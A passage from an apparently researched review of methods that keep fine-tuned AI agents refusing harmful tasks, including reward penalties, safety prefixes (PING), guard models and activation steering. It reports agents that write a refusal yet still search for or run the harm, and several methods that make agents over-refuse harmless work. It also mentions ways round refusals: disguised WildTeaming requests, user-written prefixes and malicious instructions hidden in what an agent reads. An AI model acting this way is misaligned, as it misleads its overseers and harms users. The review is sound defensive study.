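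Yang and colleagues attribute the change to a conflict between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning had taught the parent model to turn a question about money laundering into a search for its legal consequences. Reinforcement learning then rewarded queries that closely matched the user's question, because those find the right passage. Over 200 training steps, the agents answered more questions correctly, but the queries they wrote after an early search became less safe.

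The details of the reward may have strengthened this habit. A correct answer earned 1.0 if the response included a search in the required format, and 0.8 if it broke the format. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.3 if the search had found a passage containing the correct answer, and 0.2 otherwise. The agents therefore earned more for searching and for finding the passage, not only for being right. Yang and colleagues don't report a run that rewarded only correct answers, so it is unclear how much of the harm comes from rewarding success alone.

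The researchers also looked for the change in the models' activations. They computed candidate directions at the point where a query begins, each as the average difference between two sets of activations. For one direction, they compared harmful requests with harmless ones, both with an early search. For another, they compared the same harmful requests with and without the early search. During GRPO training, the activations moved along these directions towards the harmful side, ending about 2.5 times as far along as those of the parent models.

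To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Yang and colleagues steered the parent models on 271 new harmful requests with an early search. Steering raised query safety from 36.1 to 64.5 for Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 for Llama. The number of safe queries out of 267 rose from 78 to 158 for Qwen and from 57 to 132 for Llama. Many of the steered queries were about the legal or ethical side of the request.

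Steering Qwen along a general refusal direction produced even more safe queries (178), but in these the model wrote refusals into the search box. The direction that worked best for Qwen's queries was almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. The model thus seems to represent what to search for partly separately from whether to refuse, which would explain how an agent can refuse and still search for the harmful material.

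### A penalty for leaning towards harmful searches

Yang and colleagues used the same directions to prevent the damage during training. They subtracted a penalty from the task reward:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \hat h\cdot\hat d\,\big)$$

where $\hat d$ is the harmful search direction and $\hat h$ is the activation at the start of the query, both scaled to length 1. A frozen copy of the parent computes $\hat h$, so the agent can't escape the penalty by changing its own activations. It has to write something different. The copy reads the text only up to the point where the query begins, so the penalty changes the query indirectly, through the reasoning that leads to it.

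The method does not need harmful requests in the training run. On harmless questions, 9.7% of Qwen's queries and 13.6% of Llama's fell slightly on the harmful side, with an average projection of about 0.04. At the chosen $\lambda$ of 16, a projection of that size brings a penalty of 0.64, which is large compared with the maximum task reward of 1. For Qwen, about 65% of projections were positive in the first 25 steps, and fewer than 1% of queries incurred a penalty by step 50.

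After 200 steps, query safety following an early search had returned to the parent's level, with scores of 39.7 for Qwen (parent 37.0) and 24.8 for Llama (parent 22.5). Llama's refusal score was still about 4 points below its parent's. The agents answered about as many harmless questions correctly as before, and the penalty added 0.3% to the computation in each step. Using a random direction gave no benefit. That run never triggered the penalty, so the other training settings did not cause the recovery.

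Adding 8,000 harmful requests to the training data did not improve the result. With 32,000 harmful requests and no ordinary questions, the agent stopped searching or wrote meaningless queries, so the task reward is still necessary.

This is an easy way to avoid making a search agent less safe, but it doesn't make the agent safe. At a score of 25 or 40 out of 100, many of the queries were still harmful. The researchers did not test the method on other tools or against attackers who know about the penalty. Testing with factual questions also can't reveal whether the agent has started to distort legitimate searches on sensitive subjects, such as a journalist's research into money laundering.

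Anyone who copies the method should check the sign of the direction $\hat d$, because with the wrong sign the penalty would reward harmful searches. By the published definitions, $\hat d$ seems to point from safe to harmful, and the penalty works only if it does. But in the steering tests, adding the direction with a positive coefficient made queries safer, so the sign convention must differ somewhere.

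### Putting safety into the reward

A developer who can write harmful test requests can reward safe behaviour directly. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, mixed 79,168 factual questions with 12,204 potentially harmful requests, which made up 13% of the data. A correct answer to a factual question earned 1, with a small deduction for bad formatting. For a harmful request, the reward was

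$$r_{\text{safety}}=\lambda_s\Big(F+\lambda_q\sum_{t}\eta^{\,t-1}v_t\Big)$$

$F$ is −1.5 for an unsafe final answer and 1 to 4 for a safe one, depending on how helpful the answer is without giving dangerous details. $v_t$ is 1 if query $t$ is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe, and $\eta=0.9$ gives later queries less weight. In the PPO runs $\lambda_s$ was 0.5 and $\lambda_q$ was 0.01, so an unsafe answer lowered the reward by 0.75 and the most helpful safe answer raised it by 2. An unsafe first query lowered the reward by less than 0.02.

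The table shows the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered unsafely. RRB and StrongREJECT contain mostly plain harmful requests, and WildTeaming contains requests disguised to get past refusals. The last column gives accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

| Version | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent without search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 39.2% |
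| Parent with search | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 45.5% |
| PPO, success only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% |
| GRPO, success only | 23.0% | 20.0% | 78.8% | 54.7% |
| PPO, safety rewards added | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% |
| GRPO, safety rewards added | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 53.7% |

Giving the parent model a search tool reduced its safety more on the plain requests than training it for task success did. On RRB, the tool added 13 points and PPO added another 3. Training with GRPO on success alone made the agent safer than the untrained one. PPO did more harm to a smaller Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, raising its rate on RRB from 39.8% to 51.4%.

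The GRPO result conflicts with Yang and colleagues' finding. They suggest that GRPO does more damage because it credits every token in a successful attempt equally, including the query that repeats the request. The strength of the drift penalty might explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues used $\beta=0.001$ in their main runs. Zhan and colleagues used 0.05 for GRPO in SafeSearch and may have done the same in the run on success alone. They also added a term that stops the probability of selected tokens from falling, and they tested ordinary requests, not requests with an early search.

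Adding the safety rewards cut unsafe answers by more than 90% on all three test sets, with little or no loss of accuracy. The WildTeaming result may overstate the benefit, since the harmful training requests came from the same collection. The smaller model improved less. Its rate of unsafe answers fell to 14% on RRB and 15% on StrongREJECT, but stayed at 49% on WildTeaming.

A plain reward for safe final answers produced most of the safety gain. With that reward alone, the 7-billion-parameter PPO agent gave unsafe answers to 3.0%, 0.2% and 0.3% of requests on the three sets. But it rarely searched when a request was harmful, and its safe answers were much less helpful, scoring 1.84 out of 4 on RRB compared with 2.69 under the full reward. Together, the reward terms for helpfulness and safe queries made the agent's answers more useful than a flat refusal. In the agent trained only for task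 success, blocking unsafe queries lowered the rate of unsafe answers on RRB only from 32.4% to 30.5%, and blocking unsafe documents lowered it only to 31.7%.

The accuracy figures don't rule out over-refusal, and other agent studies suggest it is worth testing for. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), adding a safety-reasoning step and an explicit refusal tool, without any training, raised the refusal rate on AgentHarm's harmless tasks from 0% to 19% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 24% for GPT-5. *RUBAS* (2026) scores helpfulness alongside the safety of the agent's tool choices, arguments and final response, and reports better safety without a loss of usefulness.

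### Safety tasks in a large training run

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training on a far larger scale. Beam is a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model for coding and agent work. Its main reinforcement-learning run generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks.

Reflection kept safety tasks out of the large agentic run. It trained a separate model for alignment and safety from the same pretrained checkpoint, then used distillation to train a final model with both as teachers. Safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5% in the safety teacher's reinforcement learning and made up 1.6% of its SFT data.

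The safety tasks included one harmless request for every five harmful ones. A judge rewarded the model for answering harmless requests and for refusing harmful ones or steering them towards something safe. Most tasks were single requests, but some involved dangerous tool calls or malicious instructions hidden in earlier text. For tool tasks, the judge also saw which action would be unsafe. Reflection dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably to concentrate training on the rest.

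The two stages after SFT pulled in opposite directions. The table shows relative changes, and the last row multiplies them together.

| Stage | Refusing or redirecting harmful requests | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning of the safety teacher | +8.3% | −10.5% |
| Distillation from both teachers | −4.4% | +9.9% |
| Both stages | +3.5% | −1.6% |

Reinforcement learning made the teacher more cautious with every kind of request, and distillation reversed most of that increase in caution. The final model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in conversation and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Scaling the safety teacher from 100 to 501 billion parameters with the same data cut over-refusal by 48.7%, but also lowered its pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1%.

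Beam's results therefore don't show that 5% is enough to protect an agent's refusals during training on task success. Reflection chose that weight for a model with a different purpose, and these figures don't separate the weight's effect from the effects of SFT and distillation. A smaller team might still borrow the practices of including harmless counterparts in the reward and removing tasks the model has already mastered.

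### Whether it costs less refusal than SFT

The largest reported difference between reinforcement learning and SFT comes from chat tests. Cho and colleagues gave models harmful prompts from five collections before and after training on maths or code. Reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful answers by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while SFT raised it by 24.8.

The improvements varied, and the biggest came from a parent specialised in maths, which had given harmful answers to 63% of the prompts in BeaverTails, the largest collection. Only one parent, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, went through both kinds of training. The table shows its rates of harmful answers.

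| Test set (prompts) | Parent | Reinforcement learning | SFT, OpenThinker | SFT, s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (1,000) | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 50.3% |
| Hate speech (178) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| Physical safety (100) | 16% | 14% | 35% | 29% |
| Harmful questions (100) | 10% | 12% | 33% | 45% |
| Controversial topics (40) | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 30% |

On BeaverTails, reinforcement learning raised the rate by 5.8 points, plus or minus about 3. SFT did much more harm on most of the sets. But the two SFT models learned from different data than the reinforcement-learning model, so the training method may not fully explain the difference. The study tested chat prompts, not tool use.

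*Retaining by Doing* makes a better-controlled comparison because it trains the same parent models on the same tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B learned an arithmetic game, SFT raised its accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tests by 36.4 points. GRPO raised its accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tests. Those tests include two safety sets, but the average also covers maths and general knowledge, so it doesn't measure the loss of refusals separately.

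The advantage seems to come from training on the model's own current responses. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses the model already gives, whereas SFT often makes it imitate text it would be unlikely to write. In *Retaining by Doing*, removing the drift penalty made little difference in most cases. This is some evidence that $\beta$ does not explain the disagreement over GRPO, though the study did not include search.

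This suggests a compromise for developers who prefer SFT. They can have the model attempt the tasks, train it for one pass on the successful attempts, and then collect new attempts from the updated model. In *Retaining by Doing*, this caused little or no forgetting, but collecting attempts only once, from the original model, was not enough to prevent forgetting. For agents, keeping only the successful attempts would still discard every refusal, as Writer's pipeline for Palmyra x6 did.

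*RL's Razor* (2025) finds that training on a model's own responses reaches the same accuracy with less drift from the parent model, and that drift measured on the new task predicts forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports $R^2=0.96$ for that relationship. Drift is easy to measure during training because measuring it requires no harmful requests. But *Retaining by Doing* finds that the relationship does not always hold, so a model that has drifted little still needs its refusals tested.

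No known study compares agents' refusals after reinforcement learning and SFT on the same harmless tasks. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) trains agents both ways on the same tool tasks, but it measures tool choice rather than refusal. It finds that the agents trained with reinforcement learning cope better when tools have misleading names. SCOPE lost only 2 points of attack avoidance during reinforcement learning on task completion, but it had just been trained on safety trajectories, and the run was short.

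*AgentDoG 1.5* directly compares reinforcement learning with SFT, though the training was meant to teach Qwen3.5-4B safety. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's success on AgentDojo and AgentDyn than SFT on safety trajectories did, but SFT produced better overall safety scores and less over-refusal. SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave the best balance.

The findings above apply to an honest developer using a harmless reward. *Bait* (2026) reports that when an attacker designs the reward to encourage harm, reinforcement learning does more damage than SFT on harmful examples, because the model keeps the skills it needs to carry out the harm.

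The missing experiment would train two agents from the same parent model on the same harmless tasks, one on recorded successes and the other by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, until both reached the same success rate. It would then test both on the same harmful tasks and score their text and tool calls separately. Until someone runs this experiment, a developer with the resources for reinforcement learning has some reason to prefer it for building skill. The reward should also cover some harmful tasks and some harmless ones that sound dangerous, because rewarding only task success does not train the agent to tell them apart.

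## Starting the agent's response with a safety prefix

Adding safety trajectories or changing the reward requires training the agent again, but using a safety prefix does not. The developer only sets the opening words of each response, and those words largely determine whether the agent refuses.

### Opening every response with "I can't"

The simplest prefix is the start of a refusal. Hahm and colleagues made their fine-tuned Llama agents begin every response with "I can't". On the harmful WebDojo tasks, the web agent's refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%, and its harmful completion rate fell from 76.2% to 0%. The harmful completion rate is the better evidence. WebDojo counts responses that begin with "I can't" as refusals, so the prefix alone may have guaranteed the 100% refusal rate.

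The prefix also started the agents' responses to harmless tasks, and they completed those tasks much less often. The web agent's success on WebArena-Lite fell from 22.4% to 10.3%, or from 37 tasks to 17. On the household coding tasks, success fell from 84.3% to 46.8%, but the 84.3% probably comes from a different test run. Measured from the 71.8% in the main comparison, the drop is 25 points instead of 37.5. The prefix made the coding agent only a little safer, as it still completed 48.1% of the harmful tasks, down from 63.4%.

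A useful prefix has to leave the decision open, so that the model can refuse one request and carry out another.

### How PING searches for a better prefix

Hahm and colleagues' method, PING (Prefix INjection Guard), searches for such a prefix automatically. For the web agents, it works like this:

1. GPT-4o writes five candidate prefixes.
2. The fine-tuned agent responds to 7 harmful and 7 harmless tasks with each candidate in place.
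3. Each candidate gets a refusal score, the share of harmful tasks refused, and a performance score, the share of harmless tasks not refused. The overall score is their sum, so the maximum is 2.
4. The search ranks all candidates so far by each of the three scores. The top three in each ranking go into GPT-4o's next prompt as examples, along with their scores.
5. After 20 rounds and 100 candidates, the developer keeps the prefix with the highest overall score.

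If no candidate has yet reached an overall score of 1.5, GPT-4o gets no examples for the next round, which keeps early failures from narrowing the search.

Here is a first round with invented prefixes and invented scores:

| Candidate | Harmless tasks not refused | Harmful tasks refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I will complete this task." | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 1.00 |
| B: "I can't do anything unsafe." | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 1.14 |
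| C: "I will think before acting." | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 |
| D: "I do useful tasks and refuse harmful ones." | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 1.71 |
| E: "Safety comes first." | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1.29 |

Candidate D scored above 1.5, so the next prompt will contain examples. D, C and E are selected for their overall scores; A, C and D for performance; and B, D and E for refusal. All five go forward, but later rounds have dozens of candidates, so selection is much stricter. Without D, the best score would be 1.43, and GPT-4o would start again without examples.

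In the AAAI version, Hahm and colleagues define the performance score as the share of harmless tasks on which the agent produces no refusal phrase. An agent could therefore get a perfect score even if it clicked the wrong button every time. They measure task success only in the final test.

The search needed only about 25 candidates to find prefixes that scored optimally on the tuning tasks. However, anyone reproducing the coding experiments will have to guess at some settings, because the preprint gives both 20 rounds of five candidates and five rounds of ten, and both 27 and 75 harmful tuning tasks.

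The shortest prefix the search found, for the Gemini agent, reads "As a prudent and ethical assistant, I will avoid the potential risk". The one for the Llama web agent starts with a hash mark, so the browser software treats it as a comment, not a command. The prefix instructs the model to help with constructive tasks while "consistently refusing any requests that could be harmful or unethical".

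In one example, the agent continues this prefix by writing that it will not help buy cocaine, then ends the task with an `exit` command. When the task is to leave a friendly comment on a post, it writes that it will comment and clicks the button. The prefix seems to get the model to write a sentence about the particular request before it acts, so that if it recognizes harm, this can affect what it does.

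### Results, and what changed in the AAAI version

In the preprint, PING raised the refusal rate by an average of 68.3 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 for coding agents. Task success fell by an average of 1.8 points for both kinds. The AAAI version gives 66.2 points for the web and leaves the other averages unchanged. These are the preprint's results for the coding agents:

| Coding agent | Refusal rate without and with PING | Task success rate without and with PING |
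|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.6% → 35.6% | 71.8% → 68.6% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 1.5% → 63.5% | 72.6% → 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.1% → 29.9% | 85.5% → 82.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.0% → 73.0% | 70.2% → 71.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 3.2% → 69.5% | 83.9% → 79.0% |

The largest loss of task success, for Gemini, amounts to six tasks out of 124.

The result for the Llama web agent is the most impressive. With the prefix, the agent refused 50 of the 63 harmful tasks (79.4%) and completed 6, whereas it had completed 39 without the prefix. The parent model had completed 15, so the prefix made the agent safer than its parent. The AAAI version repeats the 79.4% refusal rate, but its main web results fit a test of 73 tasks, so the figure probably comes from the older 63-task test.

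The benefit is less certain for coding agents. The Llama and Qwen agents still accepted about two thirds of the harmful tasks. The main results for PING also measure refusals rather than completed harm, and the "I can't" test showed that a coding agent can write a refusal and run the code anyway.

The prefix reduced task success only slightly, but the web agents were weak to begin with. The Qwen agent completed only 12 of the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks, so it had few successes to lose. Neither success test has many tasks that look risky, so developers should also try the prefix on harmless tasks that sound dangerous, such as deleting an old user account.

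### Putting the safety text in the prompt instead

Developers who cannot write the start of a response can usually add text to the prompt. Hahm and colleagues used the same search to find a suffix to place after the user's request to the Llama web agent. The agent refused 14.3% of harmful tasks with this suffix, compared with 79.4% with the prefix, and completed 58.7% of harmful tasks, compared with 9.5%.

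The comparison suggests that position matters, but wording may matter too. The suffix is part of the user's message, yet it begins "My guiding principle is to ensure user safety and ethical compliance", as if the agent were speaking. An instruction addressed to the agent might work better. Text in the prompt can work well for some agents, since GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were also given suffixes and both refused far more.

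Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, propose fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one only at deployment, a rule they call Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K maths problems, then gave it 400 harmful requests. The table shows the share of responses that received the worst harm score, averaged over three seeds for the fine-tuned models.

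| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Maths accuracy | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (parent) | Plain | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| No training (parent) | Safety | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Safety | Safety | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Plain | Safety | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Using the safety prompt during both training and deployment was worse than never using it. Switching to a differently worded safety prompt at deployment did not fully repair the damage. Lyu and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism well. The model may learn to ignore the safety prompt because every training example pairs it with an ordinary answer. Models in *Safety Offset Learning* seem to have similarly learned to ignore alarming words that always came at the end of a request. If this explanation is right, developers should also keep safety prefixes out of the training trajectories,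 as Hahm and colleagues did by adding theirs only after training.

PTST also worked for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where harmful responses fell from 22.8% to 4.5% and maths accuracy hardly changed. It helped with unusual requests that the safety examples had not covered. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that begin as a maths problem and end with a harmful demand. A Llama model trained with 2,483 safety examples and tested with the plain prompt gave harmful responses to 14% of these requests, compared with 5% for a model trained without those examples but given the safety prompt at deployment.

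These were chat models, but Hahm and colleagues also tried PTST on agents. PING produced more refusals than PTST for all three open models, on both web and coding tasks. The comparison somewhat favored PING, which chose from many candidates while PTST used one handwritten text. The web agent's prompt also placed the safety section after an instruction to try not to reject what the user wants.

PING also beat few-shot prompts, in which Hahm and colleagues listed five harmful and five harmless instructions and told the agent to refuse the first kind and carry out the second. The examples for coding tasks could have been better chosen, because an agent could tell the two kinds apart without considering harm. The harmful ones were all requests for Python scripts, and the harmless ones were all household chores, such as putting a hot apple in the fridge.

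In a stronger version, Sun and colleagues filled the earlier conversation with 20 harmful agent requests, each followed by a short refusal. Their seven models then handled 90% to 99% of new harmful requests safely, compared with 58% to 92% after 20 ordinary tasks. The gains on Agent-SafetyBench were smaller, and the examples made the agents less useful on ordinary work. Sun and colleagues do not consider this a stable solution, because the inserted refusals differ from what the models would write themselves.

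### Where a prefix may fail

Fourteen tuning tasks are too few to choose well between good prefixes. If a candidate refuses all seven harmful tasks, its true refusal rate could still be as low as 59%, by an exact 95% interval. Trying many candidates adds to the problem. Suppose 100 prefixes each handle 80% of tasks correctly, whether harmful or harmless. The chance that one of them gets a perfect score is

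$$0.8^{14}\approx 0.044$$

so about four would look perfect by luck. The final test is not biased in this way, because it uses other tasks, but the search may well have passed over a better prefix. A developer could shortlist the ten best candidates and compare them on a hundred new tasks.

A prefix also fails if users can choose how the response begins. Anyone with the model's weights can leave it out. If a hosted service lets users write the opening, a user might replace the prefix or extend it with a claim that the owner has approved the request. Hahm and colleagues point out that attackers already use prefixes to get around refusals. The service should add the prefix on its own servers and reject any opening users supply.

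Some closed models don't accept a prefix. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once explained how developers could write the start of Claude's response. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, these newer models return an error if developers try this, and developers should put instructions in the system prompt instead.

Another option for closed models is to give the agent an explicit way to refuse. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, a refusal tool and a safety-reasoning step raised refusals of AgentHarm's harmful tasks from 0% to over 90% for both GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07. The additions also made both models refuse more harmless tasks (discussed in the section on reinforcement learning).

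It is also unclear how well the prefix works on long tasks. Of WebDojo's 70 harmful tasks, 47 need only one or two steps and none needs more than four, and the request itself reveals the harm. An agent working on a thirty-step task might first meet the danger at step 20. By then, its history could contain 19 responses in which the safety prefix came before an ordinary action, and the prefix might have lost its effect. On the other hand, the prefix gives the agent a new chance to stop at every step. WebDojo cannot show which effect is stronger. Comparing the same agent with and without the prefix on a test such as OS-BLIND, where the danger appears during the work, could show this.

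All of these figures for PING come from the team that designed it. The five models tested date from 2024, and none of them writes a long block of reasoning before it answers. For an agent that does, a developer would have to test whether to put the prefix before the reasoning or just before the action.

### A guard model as a second layer

A guard model is a separate model that classifies requests or responses as safe or unsafe. It can block a harmful task even when the agent would carry it out. Hahm and colleagues combined PING with two guards, LlamaGuard3 and WildGuard, and counted a task as refused if either the agent or the guard rejected it. The table gives refusal rates on the harmful coding tasks.

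| Coding agent | LlamaGuard3 | WildGuard | PING | PING and WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.2% | 12.2% | 35.6% | 39.1% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 10.7% | 31.8% | 63.5% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.1% | 32.6% | 29.9% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.4% | 53.0% | 73.0% | 75.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 11.8% | 26.9% | 69.5% | 80.8% |

Adding WildGuard to PING raised refusals by 5.3 points on average and did not lower task success any further. WildGuard alone did slightly better than PING on the Qwen agent, an exception the paper's main text omits when it says PING beats individual guards.

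LlamaGuard3 helped less and interfered more with ordinary tasks. Used alone, it lowered success on the household tasks by 1 to 5 points, so it must have rejected some harmless ones. Its instructions listed 13 categories of unsafe content, including hate and elections, but none specifically for damage to a computer. A guard for coding agents needs categories that match what those agents can do.

Both guards also checked only the first step, which is too early to catch a danger that appears later. *ToolSafe* (2026) tests guards that check each tool call. Most did well when the user's request was malicious but much worse when malicious instructions came from text that the agent had read. Many also rejected harmless tool calls once such text was in the history. TS-Guard, the guard that the paper introduces, did better on both problems. If an agent reads web pages or emails, the developer should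 test the guard against malicious instructions in that text before relying on it.

### When the guard is fine-tuned too

A developer may be tempted to adapt the guard to the agent's field as well. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues tested how training on harmless data affects guards in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026). They trained three guards on 2,000 Alpaca examples with a form of LoRA, then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and looked for refusal phrases.

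| Guard model | Refusals before training | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| WildGuard | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The drop for Granite Guardian is far too large to be due to chance, but the test is a poor measure of how well a guard classifies. A guard normally replies with a label such as "unsafe", which a search for refusal phrases could miss. Before training, LlamaGuard-3 refused only one harmful prompt, and 18 of its 20 outputs counted as neither refusal nor compliance. After training, all of Granite Guardian's outputs also counted as neither, and its activations no longer separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Training may have broken the whole model, not just its ability to recognize harm.

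A larger test of WildGuard, on four sets of harmful prompts, showed a smaller change. The share of prompts that got a harmful response rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. When Hossain and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty on changes to the activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts, the share fell to 3.6%. Granite Guardian, trained with the same penalty, refused 15 of the 20 prompts.

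Alpaca teaches a model to follow instructions, but a developer adapting a guard would more likely train it on examples labelled safe or unsafe, which could do less damage. The safest choice is still to leave the guard's weights unchanged when fine-tuning the agent. A developer who has to adapt the guard should run the old and new versions on the same labelled requests and tool calls, and count the harmful ones each version misses and the harmless ones it blocks.

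## Restoring refusals by changing activations or weights

Besides adding a prefix, a developer who has the agent's weights can change its activations while it runs, which is called activation steering, or repair its weights after training. Steering has made fine-tuned agents refuse almost every harmful task, but it also made two of the three agents tested useless for ordinary work. The evidence for repairing the weights comes mostly from chat models.

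### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering needs a direction $v$ that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Hahm and colleagues took theirs from the linear probes they had trained on chat requests. While the agent writes, they add a scaled copy of the direction to the final token's activation $a$:

$$a \leftarrow a+\alpha v$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If $v$ has length 1, adding $\alpha v$ to the activation $a$ raises the score $v\cdot a$ by $\alpha$ for every request. In a made-up example, an agent refuses whenever this score is above 0. Four harmful requests score −1, −3, −4 and −6, and four harmless ones score −5, −7, −8 and −9.

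| $\alpha$ | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 3.5 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 6.5 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 9.5 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Because every score moves by the same amount, any value of $\alpha$ that makes the model refuse the harmful request at −6 also makes it refuse the harmless one at −5.

Hahm and colleagues steered five layers in the last third of the network and multiplied the steering strength $\alpha$ by 0.8 at each generation step, so steering was strongest at the start of the response. They tested the fine-tuned Llama web agent on 49 harmful and 49 harmless WebDojo tasks.

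| $\alpha$ | Harmful refused | Harmful completed | Harmless refused | Harmless completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 34.7% | 0.0% | 51.0% |
| 15 | 16.3% | 53.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| 20 | 95.9% | 0.0% | 98.0% | 0.0% |
| 25 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 30 | 83.7% | 4.1% | 81.6% | 6.1% |

According to the paper's main text, refusals rose from 0% to 95.9% at $\alpha=20$, although the appendix gives the starting rate as 6.1%. At that strength, the agent completed no harmless tasks. When asked to buy bananas, it wrote that it would not search for them and then clicked the link to the fruit section. WebDojo's phrase matching may count such a response as a refusal, so the true refusal rate may be somewhat lower than 98%.

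The result for GLM-4 was nearly as bad. Steering raised its refusals of harmful tasks from 4% to 94%, but its success on harmless tasks fell from 69% to 6%. Steering worked much better on Qwen2.5, which completed 13 harmful tasks instead of 28 and refused no harmless ones, while its successes on harmless tasks fell only from 37 to 31. Steering can therefore help some agents, but Qwen2.5 still completed more than a quarter of the harmful tasks.

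### Directions taken from tool calls

Several teams steered tool-calling models in 2026 without fine-tuning them first. Gupta found that steering at a moderate strength cut the share of harmful prompts on which Mistral-7B made an unsafe call from 27% to 17%, with no loss of harmless tool use. But steering strongly enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls from Mistral and Llama-3.1-70B also removed 87% to 90% of their harmless calls. More than half of the calls that steered models still made on harmful prompts were unsafe, except when a model had almost stopped using tools. The steering direction seems to control whether a model acts but has little influence on how safely it acts. Nawal and colleagues steered four models that could fetch web pages, which sometimes increased their tool use and sometimes reduced it, by varying amounts.

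Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, derived the direction from harmful tool calls instead of chat requests. They recorded a model's activation just before it responded to each harmful request, then gave more weight to requests on which it made harmful calls more often than average. They rejected any intervention strength that lowered accuracy on ordinary tool calls by more than 5 percentage points in a development test.

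Steering Llama-3.1-8B away from this direction reduced the unsafe runs on Sun and colleagues' 400 harmful requests from 238 to 166. BFCL accuracy changed by −2.8 to +1.2 points across all the study's steering experiments. This is a much better trade-off than the Llama web agent's, but 41.5% of the runs were still unsafe, and BFCL is a poor test of over-refusal. The method did not clearly reduce unsafe runs for Ministral-3-8B on the same requests. For Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers could not choose a steering strength because the model made no relevant calls during development.

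The source of the direction may explain part of the difference. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three models of 24 to 32 billion parameters situations in which a policy forbade an action that the tools allowed. The models either judged whether to block the action or chose what to do next. A probe trained on the judgments could pick out forbidden actions when the model was choosing, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88. But a direction that pushed the judgment strongly towards "block" had only 1% to 4% as much effect on the choice as a direction fitted to the choices. The researchers scored the models' preferences among candidate tool calls without running them. Still, the result suggests that a developer should fit the steering direction to the agent's actions, even if a probe trained on something else detects the harm.

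### Steering only when a probe detects harm

Conditional steering uses one direction to detect harm and, if necessary, another to change the response:

$$a\leftarrow\begin{cases}a+\alpha v & \text{if } g(h)>\tau\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is a probe, $h$ is the activation it reads and $\tau$ is the threshold. In the made-up example, a probe that flagged all four harmful requests and no harmless ones would let the developer use $\alpha=9.5$ without over-refusal. Any harmless request that the probe flagged would still get the full push.

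The approach is plausible because, after fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues' frozen probes could still detect harmfulness from the model's activations at the end of the request. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, harmfulness also remained detectable during tool use. This was true even for Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusal rate fell from 94% in conversation to 10% when the researchers told it to call a tool.

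*ALTSTEER* (2026) reviews several versions of conditional steering developed for chat models. CAST switches steering on or off, AdaSteer adjusts its strength to the request, and AlphaSteer learns a change that has almost no effect on harmless requests. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) applies conditional steering to agents that operate a screen, but to make them stop on impossible tasks rather than harmful ones.

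In the most relevant test, on command-line agents, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (*Agent MechSuits*, 2026) trained a probe on individual steps from 98 malicious and 96 harmless tasks, with separate tasks for training and testing. Before each action, the probe reads the final token's activation at one layer. If it detects harm, the system adds a vector to the activation at that layer, changing only the ten dimensions most important to the probe. The table shows results on the first harmful step of each malicious test task. Broken output means repetition or text that stops mid-sentence.

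| Agent | Attack success rate | Broken output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% → 16.7% | 2.4% → 28.3% |
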